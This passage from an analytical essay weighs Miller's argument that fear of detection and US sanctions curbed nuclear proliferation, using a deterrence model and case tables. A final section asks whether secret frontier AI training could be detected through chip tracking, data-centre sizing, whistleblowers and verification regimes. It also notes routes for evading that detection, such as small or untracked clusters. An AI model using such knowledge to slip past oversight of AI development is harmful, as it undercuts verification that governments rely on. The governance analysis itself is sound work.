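With B = 10, K = 2 and C = 6, the threshold is 8/16, or 0.5, so the government starts only if it puts the chance of getting caught below one half. With no penalty (C = 0), the threshold rises to 0.8. It stays below 1 because the government still wastes its money if outsiders stop the work. With B = 1, the government never starts, because the bomb is worth less than the programme costs.

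If the chance of getting caught is 0.6, the government that values the bomb at 10 and the one that values it at 1 both hold back. Neither has a secret plant, and both can truthfully tell inspectors that they have no weapons programme. The table adds two more governments, with K still at 2.

| Value of the bomb (B) | Certain of secrecy (p = 0) | p = 0.6, no penalty | p = 0.6, penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
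| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| 4 | Starts | Holds back | Holds back |
| 10 | Starts | Starts | Holds back |
| 16 | Starts | Starts | Starts |

In the last column, two of the three peaceful states would have started a weapons program if they had been sure of secrecy, and the threat of a penalty was essential to restraining one of those two. An observer who saw only three peaceful states and one that defied the threat of sanctions might wrongly conclude that most states do not want the bomb and that sanctions are useless. This illustrates Miller's argument, but the numbers are invented and do not show how many real states belong in each row.

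How much a government wants the bomb still matters when it fears discovery. At p = 0.6 and C = 6, the government in the third row would start if the value of a bomb rose above 14, perhaps because an ally withdrew its troops, or if the chance of getting caught fell below one half. A state can therefore hold back both because it fears discovery and because it doesn't want the bomb enough to take the risk.

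In the model, p is what leaders believe, which may be far from the true rate. The penalty also deters only if it is worse than what the state would suffer anyway. If a government expects the same sanctions with or without a programme, C is effectively zero and the threshold returns to 0.8. South Africa's leaders were in roughly this position, since they believed that stopping their nuclear work would not end sanctions also aimed at apartheid. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief for states that agree to limit their programmes.

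### Discovery without enforcement

In the model, catching a programme and stopping it are one event, but Pakistan's programme was discovered and not stopped. Suppose outsiders would discover a programme 80 per cent of the time. If they always acted on the discovery, p would be 0.8 and the government that values the bomb at 10 would hold back. If they acted only half the time, p would be 0.4 and it would start. Better intelligence could do little to deter leaders who had good reason to think that the great powers would not act on it.

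In a 2015 article, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the great powers might agree not to let their friends have nuclear weapons. Coe summarises the argument in the roundtable. If the United States let its friends have them, the Soviet Union would let its own friends have them too. Neither side would gain much advantage over the other, and both would lose influence over the newly armed states, so the two superpowers were better off working together to stop everyone, including their friends. The panel that advised President Johnson in 1965 recognised that the United States needed Soviet help, and Moscow had no reason to help with a policy that exempted American allies.

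Such an agreement also depends on detection. If a superpower cannot see what the other's allies are doing, it cannot tell whether the other is keeping the agreement, and it has less reason to restrain its own allies. In 1977 the superpowers used both detection and agreement in dealing with South Africa's test site, but they lacked the leverage to end the programme itself.

Coe and Vaynman think France's nuclear arsenal was important in persuading Washington to cooperate with Moscow, but Miller thinks China's 1964 test was decisive. Coe's complaint that Miller neglects the Soviet Union matters more here. If Soviet pressure helped deter states from starting, American sanctions deserve less of the credit for the decline, although detection might deserve no less credit than before.

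American enforcement was also uneven. Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the roundtable, lists exceptions Washington made, including fuel shipments to India after the 1978 law and public silence about a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, Congress let the president waive many of the resulting sanctions for a year, then in 1999 gave him indefinite authority to waive them all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). A leader who studied these cases might expect punishment to be brief, at least if the United States needed him for something else.

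Miller accepts that enforcement was inconsistent but argues that policy still changed a great deal. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions and even considered helping France build its arsenal. His reply is partly right. A threat that Washington carries out only sometimes can still deter a state that would lose its main protector, but India and Pakistan had less to lose.

### Reactors as a source of leverage

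In his 2017 article, Miller adds that civilian nuclear power raises both the chance that a country seeking weapons will be caught and how much it stands to lose if caught. He tested the claim about detection with 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8 per cent of cases where the country had power reactors running or under construction, compared with 51.5 per cent where it had none.

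The analysts were right about equally often whether or not a country had reactors, but they overestimated 48.1 per cent of the programmes in countries with reactors and only 15.2 per cent of the others. Reactors seem to have made them more suspicious. That may be enough for deterrence, since a government that expects suspicion has reason to be careful even if the suspicion is often exaggerated. But the sample contains only assessments that the United States has chosen to declassify, so it may leave out embarrassing misses.

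Among states pursuing weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with reactors were also under American sanctions more often, in 29 per cent of the years against 8.9 per cent for those without. The difference remained after Miller controlled for whether the state was an ally or an adversary and whether the year was after 1976.

Sanctions could hurt these states more because most reactors need imported fuel. Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy in the 1970s and wanted nuclear power to reduce its need for oil. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept the American demands, because reactors would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a bomb because doing so might disrupt their plans to reprocess used fuel.

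If reactors restrain governments in this way, that restraint should offset some of the technical help reactors give to a weapons programme. Miller found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. Once he accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, he found no clear difference. He interprets this as two effects cancelling out, but the result would look the same if reactors had little effect in either direction. His percentages also imply only about 15 starts over the whole period, so a few cases can change the answer. In one version of the test, removing Iran alone made a nearly significant result disappear.

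Miller adds that Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden would arguably have acquired nuclear weapons without timely intelligence and the threat or use of sanctions. That is persuasive for South Korea but probably wrong for Sweden, where voters and the governing party had turned against the bomb. For Japan, Miller himself lists American protection, public opposition and norms as other causes, and says their effects are hard to separate.

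### Telling fear from lack of interest

The timing of the decline is the best evidence for Miller's view. If the threat of sanctions matters, states that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start programmes after the late 1970s, while states outside American influence should have changed less. A general loss of interest in nuclear weapons would not obviously produce that pattern. Miller points out that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since then, although several others have.

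The NPT was also new in that decade, and Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty may account for some of the effect Miller attributes to the American laws. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, makes a similar point about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed to restrict sensitive sales. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the laws did not. The suppliers' controls should have restrained every buyer, not mainly the friends of the United States.

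These are good answers, but the comparison still rests on few cases. South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan were among the friends of the United States with the strongest reasons to want a bomb, and all three had started by 1976, so few such states may have been left to deter. Argentina also complicates the story, because the 1978 law that cut off its fuel encouraged it to build an enrichment plant in secret.

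Taiwan is a more serious difficulty. Miller counts it as having given up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, yet General Hau revived the work in the mid-1980s, when Taiwan still depended heavily on the United States. He most likely thought he could hide it. If so, the threat of sanctions was not enough to deter him when he did not expect to be caught, which supports the view that detection mattered but weakens Miller's claim about dependent states.

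Dependence is harder to interpret than timing because it brings protection as well as vulnerability. Bell's (2023) list of American nonproliferation tools includes alliances, arms transfers and troop deployments as well as sanctions. An ally with an American garrison has more to lose by building a bomb (a higher C in the model) but also less need of one (a lower B). *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) treats allied protection as part of a security explanation, along with the level of threat and the state's strength relative to its enemies.

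Coe makes a related objection to Miller's distinction between sanctions and rewards, because threatening to withdraw aid from a state that builds a bomb has much the same effect as promising aid to one that does not. Miller replies that he never dismissed rewards, and he accepts that they mattered in Iran. Protection alone does not explain the timing, though, since American allies had garrisons and guarantees long before 1976. Dependence is therefore better evidence of fear when its effect grows after a threat becomes credible than when it merely correlates with restraint.

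Internal records could settle some cases. The clearest evidence would be a record of a leader who wanted a bomb and had the means to start, but told his ministers that he would not because the Americans would find out. Nobody in the roundtable cites such a record. Macdonald notes that Miller documents American policy much more thoroughly than the thinking of the governments it was meant to influence. Miller agrees, and blames closed archives and language barriers.

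The records that exist mention foreign reactions more often than exposure. A secret study for Japan's government, completed in 1970, advised against a bomb partly because it would leave Japan diplomatically isolated. This objection was to having a known arsenal, and would have applied even if Japan could have built one in secret. Wu Ta-you's warning to Chiang Kai-shek about a confrontation with Washington comes closer to fear of discovery. But it stopped only one plan, so it shows that the fear existed without showing that it was enough to keep Taiwan from starting.

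Silence in the archives is difficult to interpret. A cabinet might not have discussed nuclear weapons because it had no interest in them, or because its members all knew that the United States would never allow them. But if officials debated the bomb at length and recorded their worries about cost and strategy without ever mentioning discovery, fear of it was probably not decisive.

### Leaders, coalitions and norms

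Scholars who favour the demand-side explanation can accept that the threat deterred a few states but doubt that it explains most restraint. Hymans argues that leaders who want the bomb are rare, so most governments would belong in the first row of the table. The record from before the American laws supports him. Even between 1960 and 1980, when Miller thinks the threat was mostly not credible, fewer than a dozen states started programmes, and many others could have but did not.

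This puts a rough limit on what Miller's argument can explain. If new programmes had continued at the earlier rate, about ten more states might have started between 1980 and 2000. Sanctions may have prevented some of those starts, but they cannot explain why other states were abstaining before the threat was credible. Some of these states may have feared discovery for other reasons, such as an attack by a neighbour or a private American warning, but there is little evidence of how many did.

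Sarkar points out that Solingen's explanation is closer to Miller's, because countries with open economies often trade heavily with the United States. The two theories differ over timing. If economic openness were enough to prevent weapons programs, South Korea and Taiwan should not have sought weapons while building export industries. Miller's theory can explain why they started and then stopped. Openness may also restrain states through fear of discovery, like the economic ties that Kemp stresses.

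Norms are the hardest rival explanation to separate from sanctions, because the United States promoted both. Most explanations based on other motives treat the NPT as irrelevant or marginal, according to a memo for the Stanton Foundation. But Miller found that ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States each significantly reduced the odds of pursuing weapons, and he thinks dependent states are more sensitive to norms that Washington supports. Yet governments that don't want a bomb are also more willing to sign a treaty against it, so ratification may reflect low demand for weapons rather than cause restraint.

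Norms can also weaken the threat of punishment. Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, argues that democracies regard coercing one another as illegitimate, and that the United States would damage its claim to lead them if it did so. The United States accommodated Britain, France, Israel and India, and dropped its sanctions on India less than three years after the 1998 tests. If Kelly is right, a democratic ally today has less reason to fear punishment than South Korea had under Park.

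There has been little opportunity to test whether fear of discovery keeps states from starting nuclear weapons programs. Highsmith (2023) notes in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* that the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since 1998. This is consistent with both Miller's view that the threat of sanctions works and Hymans's view that few leaders want the bomb. South Korea may eventually provide a better test, because it still depends on American protection but its politicians and voters now openly debate getting a bomb. According to Kelly, American arguments have not changed their minds.

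## How much restraint is left when the cases are counted?

Nobody can list the governments that held back for fear of discovery, but the states known to have worked on a nuclear weapon, or seriously considered one, are few enough to count. Miller's 2017 tables are a good place to start because they also list states that had nuclear power and never pursued a weapon. They use political scientist Christopher Way's coding, which separates states that pursued a weapon from those that only explored one.

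### Who is on the lists

Between 1954 and 2009, 17 states pursued nuclear weapons. Seven acquired them: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. The other ten were Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Another 28 states had power reactors but never pursued a weapon, though four of them explored the option: Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia.

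The names in the tables add up to these totals, but the totals are easy to misread. The ten states that failed to acquire weapons may not all have stopped trying, since Miller notes that the programmes in Iran and Syria might still have been under way in 2017. The 28 abstainers do not represent 28 separate decisions. Seven inherited their reactors when they became independent, so Czechoslovakia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all appear. Four others never brought a reactor into operation. Ukraine and Kazakhstan count as abstainers even though they had Soviet warheads on their territory at independence.

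The lists also omit states that explored a weapon but had no power reactors, such as Algeria and Indonesia. In 1991 American intelligence found a reactor that China was secretly building in Algeria. Indonesia announced in the mid-1960s that it would acquire nuclear weapons, though Monteiro and Debs found no sign that it considered investing in the technology. Algeria would strengthen the case for detection and Indonesia would weaken it, so adding both would change the result very little. Monteiro and Debs also count Italy and West Germany as explorers in 1957 and 1958, but Way does not.

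### Coding the cases

The table covers the ten states that pursued weapons without acquiring them, the four explorers, and South Africa, which gave up finished weapons. The coding of detection is original to this reference. "Decisive" means the work would probably have continued for at least several more years if nobody outside had known about it. "Contributory" means detection brought the stop forward, made it more thorough or helped it last. "Irrelevant" means the work would have stopped at about the same time anyway. Where the evidence supports two answers, the one that gives detection the larger role comes first.

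| State | Did outsiders know before the stop? | Pressure or force | Role of detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Pressure | Decisive | It was building a hidden plant when the Americans intervened |
| Syria | Yes | Force | Decisive | Israel could bomb the reactor only because it had found it |
| South Korea | Yes | Pressure | Decisive or contributory | Park stopped after threats, but the warhead work was going badly |
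| Iran | Yes | Pressure, later force | Decisive or contributory | Weapon design work halted after exposure in 2003, but the invasion of Iraq may have helped |
| Libya | Yes | Pressure | Decisive or contributory | The seized shipment made it hard to keep the centrifuges, but Libya already wanted a deal |
| Iraq | Mostly not | Force | Contributory or irrelevant | A war over Kuwait stopped the work, and inspectors found most of it afterwards |
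| Argentina | Yes, once it announced its plant | Some pressure | Contributory or irrelevant | It disclosed the plant itself and was already reconciling with Brazil |
| Brazil | Partly | Some pressure | Contributory or irrelevant | Journalists exposed the test shaft, but nobody gave Brazil an ultimatum |
| South Africa | Partly | Pressure, mainly over apartheid | Contributory or irrelevant | Suspicion made disarming more useful, but the military threat had gone |
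| Sweden | Partly | Some pressure | Contributory or irrelevant | A secret route to plutonium was hard to hide, but voters and the governing party opposed the bomb |
| Australia | Partly | None known over secret work | Irrelevant | Its government shelved the reactor project, and its successor joined the NPT |
| Egypt | Partly | None known over secret work | Irrelevant | It never obtained a large reactor, and the 1967 war damaged its economy |
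| Switzerland | Yes, its interest was public | None known | Irrelevant | The bomb came to seem expensive and unnecessary |
| Romania | Unclear | None known | Irrelevant | The regime fell in 1989 |
| Yugoslavia | Unclear | None known | Irrelevant | Its own leaders ended both efforts |

Australia twice considered nuclear weapons, mainly because it feared China. Monteiro and Debs date the two efforts to 1956–61 and 1967–72. Australia first hoped to get weapons from Britain, then looked into making its own. In 1971 the government shelved a planned reactor at Jervis Bay, largely because of its cost, and a new Labor government ratified the NPT in 1973. In Egypt, President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted a bomb because Israel was building one. After Egypt lost the 1967 war, its atomic energy authority cancelled all its capital projects. In a January 1966 estimate, the United States had judged that neither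 country was seeking nuclear weapons, so it had no discovery to confront either of them with.

*Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) describes how the other two efforts ended. In the 1980s Romania had facilities for extracting plutonium that the IAEA did not monitor. The new government ended the programme after the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell. In Yugoslavia, a 1953 document listed producing atomic weapons as one of the programme's two goals, but its leader, Josip Broz Tito, put the work on hold in the early 1960s. A second Yugoslav effort, Program A, began in 1982 after Admiral Branko Mamula became defence secretary, and ended in July 1987.

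The codings for Romania and Yugoslavia are the least certain in the table. Nobody has shown that a foreign government pressed either country over secret weapons work, but researchers have studied these cases less closely than South Korea or Taiwan. A single archival record of an American warning could move Yugoslavia out of the bottom group. Romania is less likely to move, because a revolution explains well enough when its weapons work stopped.

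Argentina and Brazil are doubtful for another reason, because historians disagree about whether either was trying to build a bomb. Monteiro and Debs, who think neither was, write that the United States increased economic and diplomatic pressure on both after Argentina's enrichment plant became known. That pressure is the best reason to call detection contributory, but domestic causes were strong too. According to Jo and Gartzke, President Alfonsín cut the budget of Argentina's atomic energy commission by 40 per cent in 1984. That year Brazil's air force proposed exploding a nuclear device in March 1985, just before a civilian president took office. President João Figueiredo refused because he saw no benefit to security and feared the international reaction to an open explosion, which would have been the same even if the preparations had stayed secret.

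### Two totals

If every doubt is resolved in favour of detection, it was decisive in five of the 15 cases (Taiwan, Syria, South Korea, Iran and Libya), contributory in five and irrelevant in five. If every doubt is resolved against detection, it was decisive only in Taiwan and Syria, contributory in South Korea, Iran and Libya, and irrelevant in the other ten.

Restraint therefore owed nothing to detection in a third to two thirds of the cases. Both ends of that range are extreme, since they assume that every doubtful case goes the same way. The evidence for South Korea and Iran is better than for the other doubtful cases, so four decisive cases are more likely than two. However the doubtful cases are counted, detection mattered in at least five states and did not matter in at least five others, so the table would have to be badly wrong for either side to be entirely right.

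The average also hides a difference between states that took important steps towards a weapon and states that only considered one. Detection mattered in at least five and perhaps nine of the 11 states that pursued or built weapons, but in at most one of the four that only considered doing so. This fits the idea that states that have gone further have more for outsiders to find and are less likely to stop on their own. Detection will therefore appear more important in a study that looks mostly at advanced programmes than in one that also includes every state that considered a weapon.

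### What changes the result

The table below repeats the count with different sets of states. The lower figure in each cell is the count if the doubts are resolved against detection, and the higher figure is the count if they are resolved in its favour.

| States counted | Number of cases | Detection decisive | Detection decisive or contributory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the coded cases | 15 | 2–5 (13–33%) | 5–10 (33–67%) |
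| Without the four explorers | 11 | 2–5 (18–45%) | 5–9 (45–82%) |
| Without Iraq and Syria, where force ended the work | 13 | 1–4 (8–31%) | 4–8 (31–62%) |
| Repeated efforts counted separately | 19 | 3–6 (16–32%) | 6–11 (32–58%) |
| With the 24 abstainers added | 39 | 2–5 (5–13%) | 5–10 (13–26%) |
| With abstainers, and Japan and West Germany recoded | 39 | 2–5 (5–13%) | 7–12 (18–31%) |
| With abstainers, and all 13 protected allies recoded | 39 | 2–5 (5–13%) | 18–23 (46–59%) |

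Removing Syria and Iraq makes sense if the question is about restraint, since neither government chose to stop. Removing them slightly lowers the share of cases in which detection was decisive, mostly because Syria is one of the two where it certainly was. Iran is harder to classify, because its halt in 2003 came before anyone attacked its nuclear sites, but the bombing of 2025 and 2026 may partly explain why it has no weapon today. If Iran is also removed, detection was decisive in one to three of the remaining 12 cases.

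If we count efforts instead of states, Taiwan, Australia, Yugoslavia and Iran have two cases each, based on the dates in Monteiro and Debs. Iran's additional effort is the shah's, which ended with the 1979 revolution. There is a good argument for counting this way, since Mattiacci and Jones treat proliferation as reversible in their statistical model of why states give up nuclear programmes. But counting efforts hardly changes the result, because Taiwan's extra case supports the claim that restraint depended on detection and the other three do not.

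Adding the abstainers changes much more. Four of the 28 states with reactors are already in the table as explorers, which leaves 24. If the restraint of those 24 owed nothing to detection, then detection mattered in at most 10 of 39 cases, about a quarter. Leaving out the seven states that inherited their reactors raises that to 10 of 32. Adding countries with no reactors and no interest in the bomb would lower either figure. There is no natural place to stop adding them, so a claim that "most" restraint was voluntary depends heavily on how many uninterested states are included.

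Many of the abstainers also had a powerful protector. Eight were American allies for at least part of the period: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Spain and West Germany. Five belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, and Miller writes that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' nuclear programmes. If all 13 held back partly because their protector would have caught and punished them, detection mattered in about half of the 39 cases.

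That assumption is almost certainly too generous. A protector can restrain an ally by making it feel safe, which doesn't require detection, or by threatening to abandon it, which does. Japan secretly studied the nuclear option, and its nuclear industry depended on imports, so fear of American punishment may have played some part. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the many allied troops stationed there might have noticed if it had. It discussed a joint project with France and Italy in 1957, but Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after returning to power in France in 1958. On a reading that favours detection, both cases count as contributory. By contrast, nobody has shown that Belgium or Bulgaria wanted a bomb in the first place.

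(Australia was an American ally too, but recoding it in this way would make little sense. Fear of discovery cannot have kept it from starting if, as Way thinks, it started.)

Detection was decisive in less than half of the cases in every row. The share in which it mattered at all ranges from 13 to 82 per cent, mostly because of disagreements about which states to include. Better evidence on Libya or Sweden would narrow that range only slightly. Knowing why a dozen or so protected allies never started a programme, or how many secret programmes ended before anyone found them, would help much more. Adding five such secret programmes, all abandoned for domestic reasons, would reduce detection's share of the coded cases from 33–67 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

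### How published lists compare

Other researchers draw the line between exploring and pursuing in different places. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. (One announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 launched programmes, but 17 fits the country codings.) Way's list has 20 pursuers once the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which started before 1954, are added. The totals differ because Bleek codes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as exploring rather than pursuing, and counts Yugoslavia as a pursuer.

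That stricter list leaves seven states that launched a programme without getting a bomb, plus South Africa. Under the case table's codings, detection was decisive in one to four of these eight cases and mattered in four to seven. The low estimate for decisive cases is one because Taiwan, the best documented success for detection, no longer counts as having had a full programme.

Jo and Gartzke agree with Bleek that Yugoslavia had a full programme and that Australia and Egypt did not. But they keep Argentina and Taiwan on the list, which he does not, and add Sweden and Romania. They leave out Libya, and Syria's reactor came to light only after they had published. With wartime Germany and Japan excluded and South Africa included, their list has ten cases. Detection was decisive in one to three of them and mattered in three to eight.

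Jo and Gartzke's dataset shows how end dates can bias explanations of why nuclear programmes stopped. It ends South Korea's programme in 1975, when the country ratified the NPT, and Jo and Gartzke note that South Korea had received American guarantees of protection. But Project 890 continued until December 1976, when Park suspended it after American threats. A researcher who relied on the 1975 date would conclude that reassurance or the treaty had stopped the programme. The dataset also ends Taiwan's programme in 1976, so it omits the plant that Taiwan began building in the 1980s and the informant who helped to close it.

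Lists of nuclear reversals tend to be longer than the case table and to use looser criteria. Carnegie, an American think tank, names 22 states that abandoned nuclear weapons or a programme they had at least considered. Thirteen are in the case table. The other nine are Belarus, Canada, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Norway, Spain, Ukraine and West Germany. If detection played no part in those nine, it mattered in three to eight of the 22.

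Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine show that outside influence can produce restraint without detection. They inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996, under pressure from Washington and Moscow and in return for aid and security assurances. Everyone knew where the weapons had come from, so nobody had to discover a secret programme. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states to a political climate that the United States created. That explanation does not depend on outside powers having found secret work in each country.

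## Could secret AI development be detected as secret nuclear work was?

Outsiders found secret nuclear programmes because they bought rare equipment, needed large buildings, relied on a small number of experts and took years to produce a weapon. Each of these features has a counterpart in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. Many proposed agreements would ban training runs above some number of FLOP or require developers to report them. Under such an agreement, a secret project would be a large undeclared run.

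### Chips and their makers

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, doubt most comparisons between the two technologies but accept that both need scarce physical inputs. Chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear trade ever was. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a data centre, or halt production if that failed. Pakistan built an enrichment plant from stolen designs, but nobody today could secretly build a factory for frontier chips.

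Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish where the chip is.

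Trade records can show how much computing power a country has but seldom what it is for, so they reveal less about intentions than they did in the nuclear cases. South Korea's attempt to buy a French reprocessing plant looked suspicious because the country had little civilian use for one, whereas a company that orders 100,000 AI chips has an obvious commercial reason.

### Data centres and their electricity

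The largest AI sites are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. By comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. It thinks about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

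The method also works in China. In November Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lowered its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 megawatts, and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. An independent group without inspectors or spies could therefore measure a large Chinese facility fairly well.

Data centres are much harder to detect when they are small. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably identify those above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on buildings of that size. Smaller ones use the same equipment as hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one open study, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all of the few below it, so intelligence agencies may do better. But they would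 have far more buildings to check, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Deliberate concealment would make all these methods less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. The American analysts who identified a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon had good reason to suspect a bomb programme, but a data centre can serve customers one month and train a new model the next without looking any different from above.

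### Staff

Nuclear weapons teams could be small. About fifty people worked on South Korea's warhead, and South Africa's weapons plants employed at most about 300, few enough to keep the assembly building secret. Frontier AI also depends on a small group, but its members are easier to watch. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Most of them work for companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

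Insiders can also talk. Chang Hsien-yi gave the Americans evidence about Taiwan that they could not have got from a photograph. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest protecting and paying people who report violations, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers whose information led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016. Because a government could stop its staff from contacting anyone, they also suggest regular interviews with employees.

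This source of information will weaken as AI does more of the research, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer recruits whose absence others might notice and fewer potential informants. Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to be much less effective once AI systems can automate the research.

### Time to respond

The successful nuclear projects that began after 1970 took about seventeen years on average. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. That is still useful warning of new construction, but a state that already has the chips can begin a forbidden training run without building anything.

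*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the warning time shrinks during an agreed pause. Two rival countries stop advancing their AI systems, with one about six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so if the trailing country waits until month 24 to cheat, it needs only 5.7 months.

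When countries have less time to respond to a violation, deterring one takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, after about month 19, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so these dates are not forecasts. It is more convincing that an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time, because chips stockpiled during a pause would speed up any later violation. An agreement that also limited chip production would last longer.

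### Declared and undeclared sites

An AI agreement would probably start with declarations, as nuclear safeguards did. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. But inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

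The negotiators had left this gap partly on purpose. According to the experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find hidden plants, doubted that most states could produce nuclear material entirely on their own, and thought governments would not accept inspectors with wider access. Baker concludes that even with the Additional Protocol, inspectors identify suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies.

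Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic. The strongest verification systems for nonproliferation, American and Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans have had no known major failure. That record is encouraging but thin, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon with the Additional Protocol in force. Baker also doubts that many finished bombs have stayed secret, because a hidden bomb deters nobody. This argument does not apply well to AI, since a system that finds flaws in an enemy's software, for example, is most useful while the enemy does not know about it.

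The nuclear record suggests that inspecting only the data centres companies declare would leave the same gap. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each use its own intelligence services to check on the other. It borrows language from a Cold War missile treaty that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites. Suppliers could also help, as they did with reprocessing plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the records of the firms that sell them might reveal a hidden site.

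Wasil and colleagues list ten methods of verification, which they group by the cooperation each one needs.

| Cooperation needed | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Poor at showing what software a site is running |
| Access granted by the state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | The state can refuse, or limit what inspectors see |
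| Rules for chip makers | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | Chips already in use lack these features |

Most of these methods have a precedent in another field. In 2021, for instance, Nvidia made graphics chips that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But the survey draws on published work and informal interviews. It did not test the methods against anyone trying to defeat them, which it recommends as the next step.

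Uranium and plutonium leave particles behind, which is how inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration. A chip leaves no such trace of past work unless its maker has designed it to keep a record, so chips that report their own use would fill an important gap.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of news, patents, company statements and shipping information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. Itemised inventories of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the authority to demand them.

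These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. The database would contain only information that was already public, while the inventories most resemble the accounting that has worked well for protecting declared nuclear material. Krawec argues more convincingly for combining sources, since the IAEA compares what states report with what inspectors measure and what others publish.

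### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

Governments may refuse effective monitoring because it reveals too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the test case of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, how much data moves between them and what they are computing. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models.

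Daley thinks better technology could make this problem worse. AI can find violations in monitoring data, but it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a government agreed to share it. Governments that fear this will share less. The other side will be less sure that they are complying, and opponents of the agreement there will demand more intrusive inspections.

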